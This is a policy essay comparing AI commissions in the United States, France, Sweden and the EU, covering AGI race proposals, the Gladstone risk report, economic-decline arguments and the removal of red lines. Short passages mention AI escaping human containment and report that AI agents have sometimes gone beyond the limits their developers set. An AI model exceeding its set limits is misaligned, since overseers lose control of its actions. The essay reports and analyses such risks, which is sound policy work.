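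The commission's staff later weakened the claim further. Luong, who had testified to the commissioners as an outside expert in 2024, explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that matches human intelligence. Chinese policy under that heading aims at things like factory productivity. She leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips. Either way, an American reading Chinese plans in translation could easily mistake the words "artificial general intelligence" for a declaration of intent.

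Critics also found technical errors. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and confuses ChatGPT, a chat service, with the models behind it. It calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It says that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey. Correcting these errors would not change the argument, and the pages on chips and cloud computing are detailed and heavily referenced. Still, the errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge closely read the chapter behind the commission's most ambitious proposal.

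The chapter therefore supports a fairly strong warning, that a determined and well-funded rival was narrowing the gap. The commissioners gave no evidence for the kind of warning that would justify a wartime programme.

### Planning to be surprised

Kuiken answered that such evidence arrives too late. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He said they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. This supported Kuiken's argument, since the chapter had relied on estimates that put Chinese companies a year or two behind.

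The argument is a sound reason to watch China more closely, but it does not justify a crash programme, because the same argument could be made about any rival and any technology. Contrary evidence cannot count against it either, since Americans would also see no Chinese preparations just before a surprise. Obsolete recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

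A defender of the commission could reply that the missile gap only cost money, whereas coming second to AGI might lose the country its independence. The programme would then be worth funding as insurance even if China probably isn't racing. But racing may itself increase the danger. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Obsolete reprinted, asked what the United States would do after winning. Gwern argued that an American AGI would show other countries that AGI was possible and frighten them into building their own, perhaps within a year or two, so there was little point in winning without a plan for that interval.

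The commissioners offered no such plan. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer leaves open whether anyone could control it. The recommendation includes no money for controlling such a system and no conditions for its builders to meet first.

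### Congress, the White House and the Genesis Mission

The recommendation brought the commission wide attention, and many outlets covered its 800-page report on trade, Taiwan and consumer goods as a story about AGI. Congress did little in response. When the commissioners spoke to Axios, they were still presenting the report to legislators, who were busy with a large budget bill. Nothing suggests that Congress has since funded a programme to reach AGI.

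The commission's second recommendation, to end the duty exemption for parcels worth less than $800 bought through online marketplaces, was much more successful. Congress repealed the exemption in that same budget bill, effective 2027, and President Trump suspended it sooner by order. Others had campaigned against it for years, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. Repealing a tariff exemption takes a few lines of law and brings in revenue, whereas a Manhattan Project for AGI would need a budget, somebody to run it and a goal that people could recognise when they reached it, all of which the commissioners had left to others.

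The government came closest to adopting the commission's recommendation on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. In the text published by the Federal Register, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and said that America was in a race for global dominance in AI. Despite this language, the rest of the order fell short of what the commission had recommended.

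The programme itself is quite different. The University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025) describes a system in which the national laboratories share computing power and data, and a platform on which AI helps to run experiments. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science. The mission would be succeeding if AI tools helped chemists find better battery materials, even if the tools were nowhere near AGI. According to a House Republican Policy Committee memo, the president's science adviser must look for chances to collaborate with other countries. Such collaboration is more common in a science programme than in a race for a decisive weapon, although the original Manhattan Project had British and Canadian partners.

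Officials also had their own reasons for mentioning the Manhattan Project, since the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of it, as the order states. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission to the moon programme. Trump presented the order as continuing his administration's July 2025 AI plan, which already called for investment in AI for science. The commission may have made the Manhattan Project comparison more familiar in Washington, but the Genesis Mission does not count as adoption of its recommendation.

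The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since broadened its agenda. Hearings for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* included sessions on Chinese industrial policy, Southeast Asia, space and energy. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has two chapters on technology, one on China's use of data and one on its attempt to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". By then Randall Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken, who wrote the AGI proposal, was vice chair, which gave him more say over the agenda. Even so, the AI chapter covers the whole chain of chips, software and models. That is closer to Luong's argument that American companies could keep slightly better models and still lose influence if most of the world builds on cheap Chinese ones.

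### The study that the State Department bought

Gladstone's study came from a four-person firm founded the year before it received the commission, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) gives the price as $250,000. Work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, so the department was not reacting to the public excitement that followed.

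*Defense in Depth* (2024), by Harris, Harris and Beall, became public on 11 March 2024. Its cover carries a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". The executive summary describes risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction, which could come from people using AI as a weapon or from developers losing control of it. The phrase "extinction-level threat", which made the study famous, does not appear in the summary. A footnote there says only that "catastrophic" covers events up to and including human extinction.

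The authors were alarmed by the danger but called its timing and degree "highly uncertain". They warned that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and acknowledged that too much regulation could harm innovation. They took their timeline from the leading AI companies, which expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade or earlier. Those companies know their own technology best, but they also use such forecasts to raise money.

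Over thirteen months the authors spoke to more than 200 people, including officials from three countries, security experts and employees of the leading AI companies. The employees' private views were the study's best chance of adding something new. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who already believed that AI might cause extinction, thought the authors had not made good use of them. He noted in *On the Gladstone Report* that they quoted only three people to show that the companies lacked ways to keep control of future systems. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know, for example, what percentage of interviewees thought their own company was unprepared. The authors had evidently asked enough people to produce such a figure, which would have been much harder to dismiss.

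Some interviewees put the chance that AI would have "global and irreversible" effects during 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. This is a rare warning with both a date and a probability. The year passed without a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the estimates were too high. The wording was a bigger problem because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, an election result could have global and irreversible effects, and it was unclear whether AI's influence on an election would count.

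### Licences and limits on computing power

Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules for advanced AI and license its development. Under their plan, developers could face civil and criminal liability, and in an emergency officials could suspend a company's licence or impose a general moratorium. They also proposed tighter export controls, more safety research, and an international agency to check that countries kept to common rules.

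They adapted an idea from nuclear policy to work out which systems should need a licence. An "AI breakout timeline" is the time somebody would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best one in existence. A longer timeline gives governments more warning. In their worked example, the aim is to prevent anyone from producing an equivalent of GPT-4 in less than 18 months, even on the worst assumptions. A regulator can use a target like this to calculate limits on training, measured in arithmetic operations. Mowshowitz described the tiers in the full 284-page report roughly as follows.

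| Tier | Operations used in training | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Largely free, including publication of the model |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developer checks the model's score on a standard test |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developer needs approval and must guard the model against theft |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | No development for now |

GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which put it in the report's tier for models too dangerous to build, although the public had been using it for a year. Mowshowitz supported licensing but thought that no realistic ban could start below 10²⁷, a hundred times the report's threshold. A reply under his review, written in the authors' voice, objected that the numbers were only illustrations and were labelled as such in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat any number they saw as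 a proposal, as he had done himself after reading far more of the report than most people would.

The example limit soon looked out of date. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, fifty times the limit, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Enforcing the limit would have banned the leading models of both countries. Computing power is also becoming a poorer guide to danger, because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Luong describes several such gains in 2025 alone. A limit that is too strict when a government adopts it can therefore be too loose a few years later. The authors listed better algorithms among the unsolved difficulties in their plan, and they wanted the new agency to set and revise its own limits.

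### How a worst case became a clear danger

News coverage stated the warning less carefully than the authors had. CNN's story, which WebJosh's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* appears to reproduce, kept the qualification that AI could pose an extinction-level threat "in a worst case". TheStreet replaced it with the condition that AI remained unregulated. By April, Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024) described AI as posing "a clear danger" of triggering such a threat. Fox Business ran a sensational headline, *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*.

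The language brought a four-person company international coverage, some of it sympathetic. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". Headlines presented the study as commissioned or funded by the government, despite the disclaimer. But the most extreme possibility drew attention away from proposals that a sceptic could have accepted, such as an office to monitor AI progress and contingency plans for accidents.

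Calmer language would probably not have produced a licensing agency either. The State Department conducts foreign policy and has no power to license American software companies. Only Congress could create the proposed agency, and Congress had not asked for the study. The department had publicly distanced itself from the contents, so the plan reached Congress without a sponsor.

In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to AI computing power, which resembled the supply-chain controls in Gladstone's plan but also continued the chip controls of 2022. Policy then moved away from Gladstone's plan under Trump, who rescinded the rules and began to promote American AI abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) set out to remove regulations, but it also backed research into how AI models work and tests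 for national security risks, both among Gladstone's least controversial requests.

### Both warnings in 2026

Some of Gladstone's bolder ideas have since returned. In the summer of 2026, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, members of both parties backed legislation that raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous AI systems, and leading scientists called for a new international body. Gladstone and others had already proposed versions of both by 2024. Nothing connects the new proposals to Gladstone's study, but the ideas no longer seem as far outside ordinary politics as they did then.

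Gladstone's warning about weapons has held up better than its warning about loss of control. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 think-tank report, describes frontier models with "remarkable cyber capabilities" and says that little time remains to repair American defences. Harris and colleagues defined loss of control as an AI escaping all human efforts to contain it. That has not happened, though AI agents have sometimes gone beyond the limits their developers set. The Gladstone report gave no date for extinction.

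CSIS also reports that, by most assessments, China will match the new cyber capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it has not done so already. Kuiken was therefore partly right to tell his colleagues not to count on a comfortable lead, but this does not vindicate his remedy, because American companies built these models without a Manhattan Project. Such a project would presumably have hired Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling in 2026 for "pacing the frontier", with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and safety standards agreed between developers and governments.

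## France and Sweden on the danger of economic decline

The American reports warned of a rival's victory or of a catastrophe. In 2024 a French and a Swedish commission warned instead that their countries would fall behind economically if they were slow to adopt AI, though both were fairly calm about the technology itself. This kind of decline is hard to dramatise because people don't notice when their country fails to grow richer in a given year. The French commission therefore calculated how much income was at stake. The Swedish commission thought such figures too unreliable to publish, so it relied on an international ranking and submitted its report seven months early.

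### The price of a "historic downgrade"

The French government set up its commission in September 2023 to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it with Philippe Aghion, an economist who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on innovation and growth. The other 13 members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral; Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; and Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist.

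The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) makes 25 recommendations, which would cost about €5 billion a year for five years. A table lists the cost of each, €27 billion in total, and the ministries responsible. The largest items are €7.7 billion for a European chip industry and €5.5 billion for digital public services. The commissioners called the plan affordable, at 0.3 per cent of public spending, and said that the alternative was to "risk a historic downgrade".

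The commissioners based their estimate of France's potential gain on two historical comparisons. If AI did for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, French productivity would grow by an extra 1.3 percentage points a year. If it did only what digital technology did in the United States around 2000, the extra growth would be 0.8 points. Over ten years, this would compound to a gain of roughly 8 to 14 per cent, which the commissioners converted into €250 billion to €420 billion of additional GDP in 2034, about as much as French industry produces. They expected the extra growth to stop once every firm had adopted AI. They thought AI might also speed up invention and so raise growth permanently, but said nobody could estimate by how much.

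The summary says that French growth "could double". That is the upper end of the range. The lower estimate would raise growth by about 60 per cent from the official forecast of 1.35 per cent a year. Other economists expected much less. Two months later Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who counted the tasks that AI could profitably take over, estimated that it would raise American productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over a decade.

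A bigger difficulty is that the commissioners estimated what AI would add to the economy, rather than what their plan would add. French firms would adopt some AI whatever the government did, and the commissioners wrote that completely preventing its spread was "virtually impossible". The return on the €27 billion is the difference the plan would make to the economy, and they gave no figure for that. Their best evidence that policy matters came from the previous wave of technology. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per person grew by 29 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in France. The commissioners attributed almost all of the gap in growth between the two countries from 1997 to 2006 to industries that made or heavily used digital technology.

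To show what falling behind could mean, the French commissioners cited imperial China, whose rulers restricted trade from the seventeenth century. Income per head there was 10 to 20 per cent below British and French levels in the middle of that century, but only a tenth of those levels by 1900. The comparison doesn't fit well, because Chinese emperors were shutting foreign technology out, whereas France in 2024 was buying a great deal of it from America. The danger for France, as the commissioners explained elsewhere, was dependence on foreign suppliers, and that is a milder problem than two centuries of isolation.

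### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The commissioners put this question at the head of a chapter and answered: "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." They recalled earlier fears that fast trains would blind their passengers, and printed an anti-electricity cartoon from 1900. They listed risks of error, malicious use and harm to society as a whole, including an accident affecting whole systems. But they described human extinction as a hypothetical prospect that could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". When they wrote of "losing control of our future", they meant that France might lose control to other countries.

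The French commissioners wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems so that it could anticipate new dangers. They allotted €15 million to this over five years, about 0.05% of the plan's budget. The American commission of 2021 had set aside a similarly small share for testing and civil liberties. The French commissioners allotted much more, €300 million, to global governance. Although they thought the technology manageable, they wanted part of this money to go towards a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

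The French commission concluded that AI would probably have a positive effect on total employment in France. It estimated that AI could directly replace about 5 per cent of jobs, since the other 95 per cent included tasks AI could not do. It also compared 321 French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not, and found that employment grew more in the companies that adopted it. But companies that used AI for administration or marketing cut mid-level office and sales jobs.

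The evidence did not fully support the commissioners' conclusion that forecasts of the end of work were no more credible than similar predictions in the past. A fair summary would have been that the outlook was uncertain, with some reasons for optimism. The companies studied had adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and the commissioners acknowledged that these companies might be taking work from competitors, which then cut jobs. They cited a study in which American freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT's release, and an International Monetary Fund estimate implying that about 30 per cent of jobs had high potential for automation. They also acknowledged that studies of companies could not yet show the effects over several years of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

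### The counter-report

Later in 2024, critics who took catastrophic risk more seriously prepared a rebuttal, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*. They made seven criticisms in a draft summary, which still had blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations. The main one was that the commission had disregarded, without justification, the views of a significant share of AI experts. They also said that it had judged AI only by past abilities, left out the field of AI safety and played down the threat to jobs. They wrote that the report "openly manipulates data" on employment.

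The commissioners described a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote cited a different document, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They then joked that "the extinction of mankind is no mean feat!" It seems nobody on the commission had studied the warnings closely enough to notice the mistake.

The commissioners gave one reason for their reassurance about extinction, so the accusation that they gave none is a little too strong. They said that no existing AI surpassed people at every task, let alone threatened humanity. But this didn't answer the experts, who were mainly worried about future systems. The commissioners also projected the economic benefits ten years ahead, while their reassurance about extinction concerned "today's AI". A reader who accepted their forecast that machines would overtake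 people in more and more areas had a reason to ask about the dangers of 2034 as well.

The critics blamed the membership, which they said included no safety experts and was dominated by industry. LeCun was among the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens humanity. Mistral stood to gain from the proposed tax credit for training models. As with the American commission, such interests give more reason to doubt the recommendations than the description of the problem.

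The critics asked for an addendum on the neglected risks and wanted France to use the AI summit it was about to host to lead on safety. Aghion and Bouverot do not appear to have published a reply. They had answered questions from parliament's technology office on 26 March 2024 (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024), but apparently before the critics wrote their rebuttal.

### From safety to action at the Paris summit

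Britain hosted the first of these international meetings, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and the governments attending acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. France called its meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Bouverot as his special envoy to organise it. Safety was now part of one of five themes, trust in AI. The others were innovation and culture, work, public-interest AI, and global governance. About sixty countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

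The new emphasis closely matched the commission's view that extreme risks should not dominate AI policy. Bouverot's appointment provides a direct link, but the commission probably did not cause the change. The same government had asked the commission how to put France in the lead months before it wrote anything, so the report and the summit are better understood as products of the same policy.

The summit mattered more as a deadline. The commissioners had asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. That month Macron dissolved the National Assembly, and France had three prime ministers between then and the end of the year. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, Macron finally announced a new phase of the strategy at the summit, and the government worked out its outlines over the following months. Other French advisers also prepared proposals for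 the summit. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin made 18 recommendations in their report for parliament's technology office, including five for France to support at the summit.

| Commission's request | Position since |
|---|---|
| €5 billion a year of public money | No budget on this scale |
| €10 billion investment fund | State investment bank pledged up to €10 billion by 2029 |
| Computing centres in France | €109 billion of mostly private pledges |
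| More AI training | Nine university clusters, from a call already open in 2024 |
| World AI Organization | Does not exist |
| Fund for public-interest AI | A foundation began work in 2025 with $400 million |
| Capacity to evaluate AI | New institute, formed from existing bodies |

Investors at the summit, many of them foreign, pledged to build data centres over several years. The pledges fit the commission's request to attract private computing centres, but they do less for its goal of strategic autonomy, since a data centre near Paris can belong to a fund in Abu Dhabi and run on American chips.

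The commission's clearest influence came from a smaller proposal, an international fund of €500 million a year for open AI services and research in the public interest. The proposal was specific, and Martin Tisné, a member of the commission, pursued it until it was funded. He led the summit's work on that theme, which resulted in Current AI, a foundation he chairs.

The evaluation institute, created days before the summit, met some of the critics' demands. It brought together the state's cybersecurity agency and other existing bodies without creating a new regulator. This largely matched the preference of the commissioners, who had argued against putting a single French authority in charge of enforcing the EU's AI law.

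By then ministers had a newer reason for urgency, the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister, François Bayrou, described it as a meteorite that had appeared in the French sky in late January, and wrote that France and Europe could not let themselves be left behind. The headings that follow, on data centres, talent and public services, are close to the commission's, but the foreword opens with a Chinese product launched a few weeks earlier, which conveyed urgency better than a calculation about 2034.

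In France, the Cour des comptes checks what became of past recommendations. It reviewed a 2018 report by the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani and classified his recommendations by how far the government had adopted them. It found that the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, strengthened research but covered only some of the issues he had raised. In 2024, the commission asked again for some of what was left out, including AI training for students of other subjects.

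### Sweden's fall from 17th to 25th

The Swedish government appointed its AI Commission in December 2023 and gave it until 1 July 2025. Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former head of Ericsson, led the 11 members. They delivered *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024) early, on 26 November 2024, because they thought it urgent "to get important political decisions in place". On the slides for their press conference, they summed up the situation as "fara vid dröjsmål" (danger in delay). Martin Svensson, a member, said in AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024) that the early date underlined the need for urgent action. The commission also saved time by using ChatGPT to summarise its chapters and AI to translate nearly 70,000 words into English in a few days.

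The Swedish commissioners' main evidence of decline was the Global AI Index, compiled by the British company Tortoise Media. Sweden had fallen from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024, out of 83 countries. It ranked tenth in the EU, behind Finland and Denmark, and 57th in the world for government strategy. The commissioners admitted that no ranking was perfect but called the overall picture credible.

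In an annex, the commissioners explained that Tortoise had changed its method between the two years. The new version made less allowance for a country's size, so small countries generally dropped. Finland fell five places, Denmark six and Sweden eight. The commissioners argued, reasonably, that the change should have affected Sweden least because it is the largest of the three. But if the neighbours' losses are a rough guide to the effect of the new method, only two or three of Sweden's eight places need another explanation. Under the earlier editions, Sweden had slipped only from 15th to 17th between 2020 and 2023.

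Sweden's 57th place for strategy has a different weakness as evidence. Tortoise awarded points for having an AI minister, earmarked money and a strategy signed by the head of government, among other things. The commissioners recommended a strategy and expected it to improve the score, so the ranking partly measured whether a government had followed the kind of advice they gave. Switzerland came 64th for strategy and fifth for research, which suggests that a country can do well in AI without much central direction. The commissioners still proposed to judge progress by this index, with Sweden in the top ten for strategy by 2030, though they added that climbing the rankings was "not an end in itself".

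In a 2025 review of Sweden's digital progress, the European Commission was more positive, placing the country "among the leaders in the EU" while calling for companies to use AI more widely. The complaint about weak leadership had more support. SKR, which represents Swedish municipalities and regions, agreed that leadership was a central weakness. Politicians also seem to have left the subject to others. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, examined 74 Swedish newspaper opinion articles about AI published up to October 2023 and found that academics had written 31 of them and politicians 14.

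### The Swedish roadmap and its treatment of risk

The Swedish AI Commission made 75 proposals, costing SEK 11.5 billion (about €1 billion) over five years and SEK 16.7 billion over ten. The five-year cost is roughly €95 per resident, against about €400 for the French plan. Research took the largest share, followed by the public sector and training. Most of the proposals had no costing, either because they would cost little or because they needed further study. The commissioners expected large savings and higher growth but published no total, because they did not believe that "sufficiently clear and reliable estimates" existed. They were more careful here than the French, but this left the finance ministry with no estimate of the benefits to compare with the cost.

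The Swedish commission gave more space and a larger share of its budget to security. Its security chapter covers Russian hostility, disinformation, organised crime and Sweden's dependence on foreign computing. The commission asked for SEK 50 million a year for research on AI and cybersecurity, and for an AI security institute with SEK 30 million a year and a research fund of SEK 50 million. These requests make up about 4 per cent of the five-year total.

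The institute would investigate real dangers and have "a clear remit" to say when a risk was imaginary or exaggerated. The instruction is unusual, and sensible if it applies equally to exaggerated reassurance. The commissioners did not quite meet that standard themselves. They accepted that, according to some, AGI might arrive within a few years, and that society should take concerns about human extinction into account. They then regretted the attention given to "speculative risks with very low probability", without giving a source or an estimate for the probability.

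### What Sweden funded

The commissioners asked for three things in the spring of 2025: a national AI strategy based on the roadmap, money in the amending budget, and a task force in the prime minister's office to push the work through. They warned that carrying out half of the proposals would not bring half of the benefit. TechSverige, the technology industry's association, urged ministers in *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024) to make the roadmap the government's strategy. Computer Weekly reported that Erik Slottner, the minister responsible, promised a review and "prompt" action during 2025.

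The funding came on time, but only for some of the commission's recommendations. According to the city of Gothenburg (Göteborgs Stad, 2025), the spring budget funded an "AI workshop", where public bodies would build and share AI tools, and a regulatory sandbox, where organisations can try out AI with guidance from a regulator. It also funded media literacy and the training of Swedish language models. The city did not mention the security institute, or the research centres that were part of the commission's most expensive request.

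The commission may well have influenced the workshop, since it had designed it in detail and named the tax and social insurance agencies to run it. It deserves less credit for Sweden's selection to host one of the EU's "AI factories", which give small companies computing power and advice, because the decision came just two weeks after its report and Sweden had already said it wanted one.

The strategy took longer. The government published the roadmap again as an official inquiry report and asked agencies, municipalities and associations for comments, as Swedish governments normally do. TechSverige complained that this had mostly delayed the work and that ministers had ignored its suggestion to keep the commission going. A general digital strategy appeared in May 2025, but the AI strategy and its action plan came only in early 2026. According to the action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges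 AI-strategi*, the government was still awaiting comments, due by 23 February 2026, on how to adapt Swedish law to the EU's AI Act.

### Three substitutes for disaster

The one measurable advantage of reporting early was that the commission's report was in time for the spring budget, which came out before the original deadline. Reporting early was also an honest way for the members to show their sense of urgency, since it added nothing to the evidence. But they had less time to finish the harder proposals, and they left a dozen subjects to further inquiries. They could not speed up the consultation that followed, which took more time than they had saved.

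A ranking is easier to remember than either commission's economic arguments, and journalists can report it again every year. Ministers are embarrassed to rank behind Denmark. But a ranking is a poor measure of how much a country has lost. Sweden could fall eight places even as its companies used more AI. A government can also recover a few places by publishing a strategy.

The French cost estimate was the most useful of these devices for holding a government to account, because it attached a sum and a ministry to each recommendation. Anyone can now see that the government did not provide the €5 billion a year. The estimate was less successful at securing the money. A finance minister with a large deficit could accept the warning of decline in 2034 and still refuse the cost in 2025, and private investors at the summit offered a larger sum that was outside the budget.

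## The European Union's expert group and the removal of its red lines

The French and Swedish governments mainly wanted to know how their countries could profit from AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a broader task to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members it appointed in June 2018. It told them to write ethics guidelines for anyone building or using AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for governments.

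Two members worked on a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, which they called "red lines". The group's guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, included neither the list nor the term. Eleven weeks later the group published its recommendations, in which it called for one outright ban and told the EU to define red lines.

### Fifty-two members and a rule of consensus

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With the lobby associations, the total was 26, half of the group. Ten members came from organisations for consumer protection and civil rights, and four were experts in ethics. The other dozen included academics in fields such as computer science and law. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry had too many seats. The software company SAP in effect had three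 representatives: an employee, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, later defended its make-up in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She argued that companies had to take part because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, and that no faction could impose its views because the group adopted its texts by consensus. Consensus does stop a faction from forcing a sentence into a text, but it also helps a faction keep one out. A prohibition is especially easy to block this way, since the members who dislike it can offer to call the same thing a concern.

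The rules allowed the group to vote if it failed to reach consensus, and any member could write a dissenting opinion instead of signing. Nobody dissented, including the members who complained most loudly afterwards. The guidelines stated in a note on the first page that not everyone agreed with every statement, but did not identify who had disagreed or about what.

The members also had to promote both ethical AI and European competitiveness. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), they proposed to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI" and added that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was competitive. This combined harm framing with race framing. If customers distrusted American and Chinese systems, European companies could sell them something better. Even the group's sharpest critic called the idea exactly right in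 an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021). But a brand has to attract companies, which is awkward to do when it starts with a list of forbidden products.

### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

That critic was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. After several workshops, they settled on forbidden areas that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. Metzinger said other industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had ensured its removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment,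 so this part of the account is one-sided.

The red lines were removed before the public consultation began. The draft released for consultation on 18 December 2018 already had a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", in which the members admitted that they had not agreed how far these uses raised concerns. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), but they cannot be why the red lines were removed, because the public never saw a version that included them.

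The December wording was cautious. The members called identification without consent a strong legal and ethical concern, but listed fraud and terrorist financing as cases where it might be desirable. They warned that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race, but noted that such weapons might also spare civilians. One outright prohibition remained, several pages earlier in a passage on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

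In the April text, the members dropped that sentence and accepted scoring if it was clearly justified and the measures were proportionate and fair. They also moved the critical concerns from the chapter on principles to a closing section, after a list of the good things AI could do. They kept their support for a 2018 European Parliament resolution that had called for a common and legally binding position on weapons.

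The April text also added a safeguard. In a new section on trade-offs, the members wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development "should not proceed in that form". In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) acknowledged this but complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Suppose a city wants cameras that recognise every face in its main square. A red line would forbid them, whereas under the trade-off rule the city would weigh security against privacy, write down its reasons and decide for itself whether the trade-off is acceptable.

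### The dispute over long-term risks

Industry is less convincingly to blame for what happened to the passage on long-term risks. In December the members gave three examples of such risks: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. They called these scenarios speculative and said their present probability was perhaps very low, but the possible harm very high. In footnotes they explained that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had been careful. They asked for research to reduce the uncertainty.

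The final version kept a short paragraph of this section, with a call for regular assessment, although Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had disappeared completely. The members moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people thought them unrealistic. According to Klöver and Fanta, the strongest objections came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Smuha names nobody, but she confirms that the members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting and that the split was not between industry and its critics.

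The December passage was better calibrated than the April footnote. It separated how likely the danger was from how bad it would be, and called only for research. The footnote accurately stated that experts disagreed but left out why anyone was worried. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) wrote that he had helped Metzinger with some of the text that was later removed, and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

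### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his criticism within days of the guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also considered them the best text on the subject anywhere in the world. At a conference reported by Times Higher Education, he defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay or avoid regulation. He told Klöver and Fanta that both governments and companies did it, and that Europe needed binding rules with democratic legitimacy.

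Smuha answered that the Commission had asked the group for voluntary guidelines, so complaints about the lack of binding rules were misdirected. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI, that nobody had declared a pause on new ones, and that the group had since advised on regulation in its second report. The group had also set up a small legal team to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law, and the final text made obeying the law a separate condition of "trustworthy AI".

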